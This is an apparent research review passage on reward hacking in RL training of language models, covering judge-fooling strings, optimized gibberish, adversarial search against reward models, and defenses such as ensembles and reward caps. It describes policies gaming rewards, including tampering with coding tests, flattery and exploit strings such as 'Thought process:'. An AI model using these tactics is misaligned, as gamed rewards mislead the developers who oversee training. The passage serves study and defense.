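In the three control runs, the policy exploited nothing on the list. This is only weakly reassuring, because larger policies have collapsed onto such strings even when nothing had been planted, and the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw began only after about 450 iterations.

How often a policy produces a rare pattern is also hard to measure. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples from each starting policy for each set of problems. If a pattern is absent from all 4,000, its rate is probably below about 1 in 1,300, but a long run could still produce it many times.

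The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate such low rates for exploits in coding problems. It started a model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the earliest checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. The method looked for deliberate exploits, but most early ones seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits came with reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass".

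The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Over the first three checkpoints, it perfectly separated the exploits that became common from those that didn't. The test was easy, though, because most of the negative cases came from models that nobody had trained to exploit anything. EleutherAI also trained its models on examples rather than with reinforcement learning, and warns that a policy can find exploits that nobody is monitoring.

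### Exploits that were not on the list

*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes such a case. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Around step 400, the policy's judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Only 6.7% of the responses the judge marked correct contained the reference answer. The policy had learned a style of headers, bullets and bold text that led the judge to mark wrong answers correct. None of the 14 families covers this, since the closest is a short verdict wrapped in HTML or Markdown. The other models and reward mixtures the researchers tried behaved normally.

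The *Gaia2* paper (2026) describes a similar surprise from using the agent benchmark's verifier as a reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the judge and made it accept wrong results. The developers fixed the problem by adding a general style check, but only after the agent had found the exploit.

Lyu and colleagues' results can't show how common unlisted exploits are. They recorded exploitation only when wrong answers came from one of their 14 families, so a run with no recorded exploitation could still contain an exploit outside the list. They also note that larger policies may find patterns that aren't on it.

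The newest judge they audited, Qwen3.8-27B, passed "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never passed the other 12 strings. They estimated that the exposure of these patterns would stay below 0.17, so they didn't train a policy against it. These results are good evidence that the 14 strings are harmless with this judge. They may also slightly raise the odds that the judge rejects other empty answers, since judges that learned to reject opening sentences also learned to reject punctuation.

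The clean result is little evidence about strings of a different kind. Another 2026 judge in the study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems but no other string on more than 3.2%. If the list had left out "{", this judge would have looked almost as safe as the newer one. A string's false-positive rate can also differ from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points, so testing one string may not show how a judge handles even the rest of that family.

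Li and colleagues found that string tests and training could disagree in both directions. They tested two specialized judges on Zhao and colleagues' ten strings and on a larger set they had found by automated search. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one string worked, as a range across four datasets.

| Judge | Ten listed strings | Strings found by search | Policies trained against the judge |
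|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 0% to 0.3% | 49% to 99.8% | No collapse |
| General-Verifier | 0% to 0.02% | 0% to 3.8% | Collapse in all 5 runs |

Omni-Judge had a serious flaw that the short list missed, but the small policy never wrote the strings needed to exploit it. General-Verifier looked safe on both sets. During training, though, the policy wrote unfinished solutions with no answer, and the verifier supplied an answer itself and accepted them. (Zhao and colleagues had measured much higher rates for both judges with the same ten strings.)

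### Finding a planted bias without its name

Exploits of judges that grade open-ended writing are harder to list, because they often consist of a style instead of a fixed string. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL for this problem. Its judges score responses against written criteria (a rubric), and the researchers add a known bias:

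reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 if the response has the planted feature.

The researchers trained the policy on the total score and tracked the ordinary score separately. They planted four features, one at a time: particular words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format. With two datasets, this gave eight runs of a 4-billion-parameter policy.

The policy exploited the planted feature in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers think it never did so in the other two because the feature was rare in those tasks. The policy usually found a feature sooner if the feature had tended to accompany good responses early in training. It took more than 450 steps to exploit self-praise, which tended to accompany worse responses in both datasets. On a medical benchmark, a policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained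 without a planted bias.

To test whether the exploit could be detected without knowing in advance what it was, the researchers gave an AI agent the prompts, responses and total scores from each run, but did not tell it which feature had been planted. The agent compared early responses with late ones, proposed a shortcut that might explain the change, and measured how that shortcut spread. The best version of the agent found exploitation in all six runs and identified when it began to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

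Comparing responses over time can therefore reveal a pattern that nobody named in advance, but only once the policy has started to exploit it. All four planted features were well-known kinds of bias, and each run had only one, so the experiment doesn't show how well the agent would do with an unfamiliar exploit or several at once.

### Generating the tests automatically

Software testers find unknown bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of automatically altered inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to the programs that check math answers, tool calls and code. Ray wrote a deliberately flawed version and a stricter version of each checker and gave both the same altered responses. The flawed math checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers, and the strict one accepted none. When Ray altered the successful exploits again, the flawed checker still accepted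 every resulting case and the strict one rejected them all.

Ray generated the alterations from templates for known types of bug, so they mostly produced new examples of familiar flaws. Ray cautions that the alterations don't represent everything a trained policy might write, and that the strict checkers' perfect record covers only the generated cases. However, an auditor could compare checkers without a list by running two different ones on a policy's own responses and examining every disagreement, including those caused by patterns nobody had thought of. This would miss any flaw that both checkers share.

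Systematic changes can also expose a flaw in an unexpected place. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 kinds of change to correct math answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. One change made the answers off by one. A checker rejected all of these when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upward, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. Xin had to think of testing off-by-one answers but did not have to anticipate the threshold. An auditor who tried only small numbers would have missed the flaw.

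Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, had an AI agent invent the kinds of change too. The agent reads a judge's instructions and some example inputs, then designs tests for that judge. For a toxicity judge, one test adds a polite-sounding insult to a neutral text and checks that the toxicity score doesn't fall. Across judges of five qualities, the agent produced 108 suitable kinds of test, compared with seven from a fixed, human-written library. The generated tests found flaws in the professionalism and toxicity judges, where the library had found none. *BiasScope* (2026) also uses language models to look for judge biases outside any predefined list.

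These methods make lists longer and better suited to each judge, but their coverage still depends on what the generating model can produce. Ludwick and Hsiao also chose the six general requirements their agent works from, such as consistent scores when the test is repeated.

### Estimating what a list leaves out

Random sampling, unlike a hand-picked list, can provide an estimate of what is missing. *STADS* (2018) adapts a method from ecology to software testing by treating each kind of program behavior as a species. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next random test reveals a new species is

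number of species seen exactly once / number of tests.

Suppose an auditor samples 2,000 responses from a policy and sorts them into kinds, and 10 kinds appear exactly once. The next response then has about a 10/2,000, or 0.5%, chance of being a new kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that when no test has exposed an error, this kind of estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will. For a list of 14 families with one string each, the same formula gives 14/14, or 100%, which is meaningless because nobody drew the strings at random. The 0.5% estimate is meaningful, but only for the policy that wrote the responses, and training changes that policy.

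The overlap between two independent searches also gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Li and colleagues ran their automated search twice on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the random seed. The first run found 710 strings that fooled the judge and the second found 705, with 436 in common. If the runs were independent and all such strings were equally easy to find, there would be about 710 × 705 / 436, or 1,150, in total, of which the two runs found 979. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same calculation gives about 14,700 strings, of which the runs found 9,128. Both totals are probably too low because some strings are easier to find than others. They also count only strings this search could reach, which had at most seven tokens, so they exclude a fragment repeated up to the length limit.

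## What does adversarial search find that a fixed audit misses?

Adversarial search finds exploits that are specific to one reward model and that few auditors would think to include in a fixed set. A researcher trains a second model to write bad responses that the reward model under test scores highly, and these responses become the test set.

The search needs evidence, independent of the score, that a high-scoring answer is bad, because good answers also score highly. The main methods differ in where that evidence comes from.

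### Setting two reward models against each other

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, takes an ordinary chat model with 8 billion parameters and trains it by reinforcement learning to maximize

R₁ − λ·R₂ if R₁ is above a threshold, and R₁ − C otherwise.

R₁ is the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from the other model, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is the average R₁ of the chat model's original answers to the same prompt. C is a constant that keeps the search policy from benefiting from any response below the threshold. The policy does best when it writes a response that scores above the threshold on R₁ and very low on R₂.

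The weight λ on the other model's score was between 8 and 12, which steers the search away from responses that both models score highly. Suppose that one response gets 5 from the target and 2 from the other model, while a second gets 0.5 and −2. The plain difference is larger for the first response (3 against 2.5), but with λ at 10, the first earns −15 and the second earns 20.5. When the researchers gave the two models equal weight, the success rate in a controlled test fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero.

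Disagreement between reward models is a sign of low response quality only when it is large. R₁ − λ·R₂ had almost no correlation with a gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on responses from the search policy.

In the controlled test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. An attack counted as a strict success if the target scored it above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On 128 new prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time, while replacing words with synonyms and rewriting answers in styles such as Shakespearean English never did. Such edits barely change what an answer means, so they rarely make the two models' scores diverge.

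Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three of the top reward models on RewardBench. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each response, judged 50 pairs per method. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the adversarial response but the annotators preferred the other one.

| Reward model | Adv-RM | Synonym replacement | Ordinary policy trained too long | Weakness that Adv-RM found |
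|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 13% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% | Missing punctuation |

The standard errors are around 5 points, so the gap between 83% and 79% is within noise, but the gap between Adv-RM and the other methods is far too large to be. An auditor could strip the punctuation from a thousand answers in a few minutes, but this would have revealed a problem in only one of the three models.

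The researchers also asked two AI judges to compare the pairs. The annotators had counted 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successes, but DeepSeek-R1 counted 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial examples may fool the AI judges too. An AI judge used to confirm the results of a search can therefore miss exploits that the search found.

### Optimized gibberish

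Adv-RM's search policy writes mostly readable text because it starts as a chat model and nothing pushes it far from natural language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed the restriction to readable text. Its main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2.

The researchers scramble the search policy's responses before the reward model scores them. In one version, a fixed random permutation swaps every token in the vocabulary for another, so a fluent sentence about dogs becomes a jumble of code fragments and pieces of foreign words. The researchers train the policy with GRPO, and it receives only the score, not the scrambled text. In the other version, the policy comes from a different model family, and the researchers decode its token IDs with the reward model's vocabulary, which scrambles the text just as thoroughly.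 In both versions, a person can see that the output is gibberish, so the researchers don't need a second reward model to establish that it is bad.

The researchers trained the search policy on 10,000 real user prompts. They then sampled eight responses to each of 100 other prompts and compared these responses with GPT-5's answers and with random sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Response | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
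|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Random permutation, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Random permutation, after training | 43.78 | 100% |
| Other family's tokens, after training | 33.64 | 97.6% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

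A sister model built on Qwen3 had the same problem to a lesser degree. GPT-5's answers averaged 8.12, and the two kinds of optimized gibberish averaged 14.81 and 16.86. The lower-scoring kind still outscored GPT-5 on 93% of responses.

### Why random gibberish looked safe

An auditor worried about unfamiliar inputs might well have put gibberish in the audit set, and the top-ranked model would have passed, because none of the 800 random sequences scored above GPT-5's answer. The scores were also close together, with the lowest of the eight sequences for each prompt averaging −4.16 and the highest −2.33, so the auditor would have had no reason to expect a score of 43. The random sequences were as long as the search policy's responses could be, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

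A random sample describes the typical response of its kind. Even if 800 random sequences all fail to beat GPT-5, up to about 0.4% of such sequences could still beat it. If only one in 10^1,000 of the roughly 10^10,460 possible sequences scored above 40, no sample would ever contain one, but an optimizer would have 10^9,460 to find. Training builds on whatever scored a little better instead of drawing sequences at random, so a sequence's rarity in a random sample is a poor guide to how hard it is to reach.

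An audit that tested only the first 500 tokens of each response to save computation would have missed the exploit. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the other-family version to different lengths, and at every length they tried up to 1,792 tokens, the shortened responses scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the average score jumped from about 7 to more than 30. They ran this test only for that version and only on the Llama-based reward model, so it's unclear how common such jumps are.

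### Do exploits transfer between reward models?

The evidence so far mostly suggests that an exploit found on one reward model won't work on most others, so a shared library of exploits may not make a good fixed audit. Bukharin and colleagues tried each model's attacks on the others and found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

That result is partly built into the method, though. Adv-RM earns its reward from responses that one reward model scores high and another scores very low, so it is unlikely to find an exploit that works on both. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model was the second reward model in the attacks on the other two, so those attacks were selected for very low Nemotron scores and were unlikely to work on it.

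Adv-RM searches for disagreement between reward models, so it misses responses that every model overrates, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, argue that this matters most for flattery and for gaming the tests in coding tasks, because reward models trained on similar data share those biases. They instead train their search policy against a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal state. The classifier learns to recognize exploits while the policy learns to evade it. After they retrained reward models on exploits from this search, policies trained with those reward models gave in to mistaken users 43.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% after retraining on Adv-RM's examples. For gaming the coding tests, the rates were 32.3% and 36.4%. These figures are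 for one model, but the ordering was the same for the other two models in the study.

Christian and colleagues had their ten reward models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, while one chose "Sports bra" and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.55, so a search that finds one model's favorite answer would often find a different answer if run on another model. But Li and colleagues report that the strings they found by searching yes/no judges also affected a 70-billion-parameter reward model that gives numerical scores.

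Exploits carry over well between prompts. The gibberish worked on prompts that weren't used to train the search policy. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, report the same for process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. They searched for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the tokens they found also raised the average score of flawed solutions to the 2025 problems, from 0.305 to 0.924. The tokens were mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting. So the weakness is in the reward model, and a policy that finds it on one prompt can use it on many. An auditor has to repeat the search for every new reward model, including a repaired version of the old one.

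### Retraining on what the search finds

Training on the adversarial examples can also repair the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues built preference pairs with each adversarial response as the rejected one and an above-average response from the starting policy as the chosen one. The attacks succeeded so reliably that the pairs needed no human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and ran the search again on the new model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

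Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. The highest quality they reached was only slightly better, so the main benefit is that training is less likely to go wrong if it runs too long. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed (84.0% against 83.3%). Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect this happens because the adversarial responses are too similar and the reward model overfits to them.

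Ordinary training took 224 GPU-hours in their setup, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round adds 192 for the search policy and 32 for the new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

Some of the benefit may be possible without adversarial search. One comparison method simply adds pairs in which the rejected response belongs to a different prompt. It also did well, although training was less stable than with Adv-RM. Part of what the reward model lacked may therefore have been any contrast between a sensible response and a very odd one.

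Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, got a similar result with a lighter search. Adding about 4,000 failures to 42,537 training pairs made their reward models more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspellings, but not to capitalization. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. They say the method can't generate every possible failure, so they don't claim that the repaired model is universally robust.

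### Would an ordinary policy ever get there?

Neither Adv-RM's objective nor the gibberish search includes a KL penalty, and the gibberish search also scrambles the vocabulary. A developer could reasonably object that no real training run is set up this way, so training would not reach these exploits even though they exist.

The objection is strong for the gibberish. By the earlier estimates, its reward lead over GPT-5's answers outweighs the KL penalty only when β is below about 0.001 for one particular random string, or 0.12 for a repeated fragment. The published examples mix repetition with variety, so their thresholds would fall somewhere between.

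Scrambling also lowers the score at which the search starts. The search policy began with scrambled text that averaged −18.15, so a half-formed exploit that scored −5 or +5 counted as progress. An ordinary policy begins with sensible answers, which this reward model probably scores well above that. If it happened to write half-formed gibberish, the gibberish would usually score lower than the policy's other answers, and training would discourage it. The jump in score near full length is further evidence of this, since text containing most of an exploit scored lower than a good answer. An ordinary policy could still find an exploit, but this suggests that it would have to get through a stretch of low scores first.

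The table of human evaluations contains more direct evidence. Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. People judged only 18% to 24% of the resulting pairs to be successful attacks, and in the controlled test the strict success rate was 1.3%. Most of the over-trained responses were still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. Even with that much training, ordinary optimization missed most of what the search found. Similarly, a small policy never exploited the flaw in Omni-Judge.

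Several searches that stay close to ordinary text still succeed. Li and colleagues build their strings from tokens to which the judge assigns high probability at that point in the conversation, so that a policy could plausibly write them. (A string that is likely under the judge may still be rare for the policy, as with Omni-Judge.) Pathmanathan and Huang guide a language model token by token, allowing only its most probable next tokens and choosing among them by the reward model's score. To make sure the results are bad, they use a model trained on preference data with the labels reversed. In this setting, random edits and prompting a language model to vary named attributes also found high-scoring bad responses. The guided search had a clear advantage only in finding good responses that scored too low.

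Beigi and colleagues include a KL penalty specifically to keep their search policy from writing degenerate text. The policy still learned to flatter, write at length and tamper with tests, even where it had no incentive to. A policy trained only on the coding task gave in to mistaken users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2% before training. Their search therefore answers the objection for fluent exploits, but not for repeated fragments or gibberish.

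The retraining results are the best reason to take the exploits seriously. Removing the weaknesses that Adv-RM finds kept ordinary training stable for two to three times as long, which suggests that ordinary policies sometimes come near them. Many developers also train without a KL penalty, as was the case for the policies that collapsed into producing random characters when scored by a math verifier.

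### What a failed search proves

A successful search produces an exploit, but a failed search shows only that this method, with this budget and this starting model, didn't find one. In the controlled test, synonym replacement never achieved a strict success, while Adv-RM succeeded on every prompt against the same reward model. Anyone who had run only synonym replacement would have wrongly concluded that the reward model had no exploits.

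A sophisticated search can fail in the same way. Tiwari and colleagues ran three kinds of test on a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family. Their token search inserted optimized tokens between the question and a flawed solution. With 100 tokens, the average score fell from 0.658 to 0.437, and they describe the model as resisting this attack entirely. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy against the same model, and the policy learned to avoid errors by writing almost nothing. Policies trained against the process reward models in this study earned scores above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

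The difference probably arose because the two methods could change different things. This reward model gives a solution the score of its worst step. The token search could add text to a flawed solution but had to leave the flawed steps in place, which kept the score low. The policy could leave those steps out. In this case, a fixed test had given a better warning than the search. When the researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions, the reward model's scores barely changed.

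General-Verifier looked safe in Li and colleagues' search, but policies exploited it during training with unfinished solutions much longer than the seven tokens the search allowed.

Adv-RM's failure to find exploits after two rounds of retraining needs the same caution, because the reward model had by then been trained on Adv-RM's own output. The failure is good evidence that the model no longer gives high scores to the kind of exploits Adv-RM produces, but weak evidence about exploits that both reward models share, and even weaker evidence about text that a chat model would hardly ever write. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on gibberish for future work.

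When a search finds no exploit, how much that should reassure a developer depends on how often the search finds exploits that exist. Suppose that nine out of ten reward models have an exploit the search could find, which is plausible given that Adv-RM broke all three leading models it attacked. If the search finds such an exploit 80% of the time, a model still has a 64% chance of having one after one failed search. A second failed search would lower that to 26%, but only if the two fail independently, and two runs of the same method tend to miss the same things. A developer can measure the search's success rate by planting a known weakness in a reward model and checking how often the search finds it, which gives a rate for weaknesses like the planted one.

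## Which defenses work on outputs the reward model has never seen?

Several defenses reduce the damage from unfamiliar outputs even when no one has identified the exploit, but none has eliminated it. A developer can combine several reward models, cap the reward, penalize text that is improbable under the reward model's training data, or retrain the reward model on what the policy currently produces. Only retraining with new labels adds evidence about how good the unfamiliar outputs are, and it can't do so until the policy starts producing them.

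### Pessimistic ensembles

Reward models that differ only in their random seed often disagree about unfamiliar responses, so a developer can treat disagreement as a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k of k reward models:

mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst case = min(R₁, …, R_k)

variance-penalized = mean − λ · variance of R₁, …, R_k.

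The worst-case and variance-penalized scores are pessimistic, since they drop when the models disagree.

The researchers trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same preference data and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. They mislabeled 25% of the pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they used the mean score to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, the gold score eventually fell, but it did not fall when they used either pessimistic score. The final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models.

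Under PPO, pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimization, but stopping it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, stopping it required β = 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

Those five reward models all started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues also built ensembles whose members had separate pretraining. When their largest models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the win rate against the starting policy rose from 85.3% with a single model to 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five that didn't. (To make the models' scores comparable, the researchers removed the arbitrary constant for each prompt by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair.)

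Reinforcement learning still found exploits that fooled whole ensembles. Besides the overused lists described earlier, summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, perhaps because saying less leaves less room for error. Policies trained on individual ensemble members changed in the same ways.

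### An error that every member shares

An example with three reward models shows why such exploits survive. The variance penalty uses λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n selection.

| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Gibberish that fools only model A | 20 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | −35.3 |
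| Repeated fragments that fool all three | 20 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 18 | 18.7 |

The mean ranks the gibberish above the excellent answer, but both pessimistic scores reject it. None of the three scores rejects the repeated fragments, because the models' ratings of them vary exactly as much as their ratings of the excellent answer.

Whether an ensemble catches an error depends on where the error comes from. If it comes from random starting weights that the preference data never changed, the models' scores for repeated fragments spread widely, and pessimism works. But if it comes from a feature of a shared pretrained network, every model built on that network overrates the fragments in the same way.

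An ensemble of reward models leaves some exploits even when its members' errors are independent. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of overrating any given kind of strange output. All five would then overrate about 3 in 10,000 kinds, and optimization favors those kinds. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but were overconfident about inputs far from their training data. Optimization moves a policy toward such inputs.

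### Two judges and a veto on disagreement

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to AI judges that grade answers from 1 to 5 against written criteria. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The policy scored 0.257 before training.

| Judges used in training | How the ratings were combined | HealthBench score |
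|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average, dropping disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, dropping disagreements | 0.364 |

Plainly averaging the two judges' ratings did worse than using the better judge alone. To weight by confidence, the researchers took the probabilities a judge assigned to the ratings from 1 to 5 and weighted that judge by 1 / (1 + variance of that distribution). To drop disagreements, they replaced a response's reward with its group's average whenever the two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points. This makes the response's advantage zero, so it has no direct effect on the update.

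Dropping a response is milder than pessimism because it doesn't discourage the policy from writing that response again, though a response that fools one judge still earns no reward. Liu and colleagues also warn that if one judge correctly detects a danger that the other misses, dropping the response discards that warning.

The improvement in the table is less certain than it looks. The researchers also tried different thresholds for the first pair of judges on a smaller set of test questions. Dropping 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273. A real effect is unlikely to vary this erratically, so differences between training runs probably account for some of the variation. On a set of science questions, the method scored an average of 0.412 over five runs and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that is not statistically significant.

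The judges in the experiment also share an error: they overrate long answers. The untrained policy's answers averaged 1,610 characters. After training with one judge at a time, the average rose to between 3,016 and 4,742 characters for the four judges with published lengths. If two judges both overrate long answers, they don't disagree about them, so the filter keeps them.

### Capping the reward

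A developer can instead accept that some scores will be wrong and limit how much the policy can gain from them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the score through the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model:

reward = σ(score − score of a reference response).

The reference policy writes the reference response to the same prompt. The reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater would prefer the policy's response to the reference response, so it lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest when the two responses score equally, as they roughly do when training starts, and flattens as the policy's score rises further above the reference score. The researchers averaged the reward over ten reference responses, although one worked about as well.

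Researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length. The policy won 70.8% of comparisons when trained on the capped reward and 0.1% when trained on the raw score. One policy trained on the raw score, asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, wrote about "adaptive aeronautical nebulae" and "celestial gardens". This is a rare published case in which ordinary training, with nobody searching for exploits, produced near-gibberish.

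The type of cap matters. Clipping each score to within one standard deviation of the running average gave a win rate of 0.0%, probably because that cap rises with the policy's scores.

A cap can greatly reduce the 26.3-point lead that optimized gibberish had over GPT-5's answers. If GPT-5's answers score 2.5 points above the reference response, the capped rewards are about 1.00 for the gibberish and 0.92 for GPT-5, a lead of 0.08. For a repeated fragment with a KL term of 218 nats, the break-even β would fall from 0.12 to about 0.0004, so a very weak KL penalty would be enough to keep such a fragment from dominating the policy's outputs.

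But the gibberish still ranks first, and GRPO largely undoes the cap. If three responses in a group earn 0.92 and one earns 1.00, the last one gets the same advantage as if it had scored 26 points higher than the others. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit under GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with the capped one. With a Qwen policy that never collapsed, the raw score did slightly better (84% against 81%). They offer a different explanation, that large rewards destabilize the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward and that GRPO doesn't have. Both explanations could be right.

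The density-ratio guarantee described earlier also requires a cap on the reward. The starting policy's capped reward averages about 0.5 because its responses and the reference responses come from the same distribution. No response can therefore earn much more than 0.5 above the average. But Fu and colleagues used a β of 0.005, which still allows density ratios of about e^100, so the capped policy's good results don't come from that guarantee. The researchers say that the cap delays exploitation, which gives a developer more time to stop the run.

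### Penalizing text outside the data's support

A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, but the reward model may be reliable on responses the reference policy rarely writes and unreliable on some it writes often. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead penalize distance from the reward model's training data.

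They keep the reward model's original language-model output alongside the new score and train it to predict the next token in the preference data. This gives a probability b for every token in a response. A response counts as unsupported if any of its tokens has a b of 10⁻⁴ or less. The penalty acts through PPO's critic, which learns to estimate how well an unfinished response will turn out. After each token, the critic's training target is

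the usual estimate, if b(token | preceding text) > 10⁻⁴

−15, otherwise.

The value −15 is meant to be lower than that of any ordinary response, so the policy learns to avoid the token that led to it. Supported responses keep their usual values, whereas a KL penalty also discourages the policy from moving toward good answers.

To check that the threshold separates reliable scores from unreliable ones, the researchers paired each response from an ordinary PPO run with the starting model's answer. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the response was supported and on 58.1% when it wasn't. In two more runs, the gaps were 9 and 16 points.

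In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and used GPT-4o in place of human raters. After 158 steps, the policy trained with the support penalty beat the starting model in 61.5% of comparisons, compared with 51.8% for a worst-case ensemble and 46.8% for ordinary PPO. The method adds almost no computation because the reward model makes both predictions at once.

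Random gibberish should rarely get past this penalty. Kwa and colleagues found a string whose tokens had an average probability of about 1 in 24,000 under the Llama chat model. If b has an average that low, at least one token must fall below the threshold.

Testing each token separately can miss a response that is strange only as a whole. Loops are harder to catch because repeats are so predictable that every further token could have a probability well above 10⁻⁴, even though no preference pair contains such a loop. The penalty would have to catch the first few repeats, but a loop like "ensure quality and quality" starts with ordinary words. For a near-empty answer such as "Thought process:", detection depends on the probability b assigns to stopping after the colon.

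The method also can't correct a bias that the reward model learned from familiar responses. Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model and familiar prompts. An unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

### Retraining on what the policy writes now

Iterated RLHF changes the reward model itself, unlike ensembles, caps and support penalties. After each round of policy training, the developer retrains the reward model using new comparisons of the current policy's responses.

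Collecting new comparisons from the current policy can reveal exploits that a fixed audit missed, because an exploit is easier to find once the policy uses it often. Suppose an exploit appears in one of every 100,000 responses at first, so an audit of 2,000 would almost certainly miss it, and training then raises its rate to 10%. If the developer now samples two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, about 200 of the 2,000 will contain the exploit. Raters can mark these responses as bad. Before training a new reward model, the developer can measure how often the old one disagreed with the raters.

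The timing of new comparisons matters because the reward model learns how to score an exploit only from pairs in which exactly one response uses it. If 10% of the policy's responses use the exploit, about 180 of the 1,000 pairs are of this kind. At 99%, only about 20 are, and once every response uses the exploit, none are. Adding the new pairs to the old ones doesn't fully solve this, because there is still no pair that compares the exploit with an ordinary answer. A developer could avoid the problem by comparing the current policy's responses with the starting policy's.

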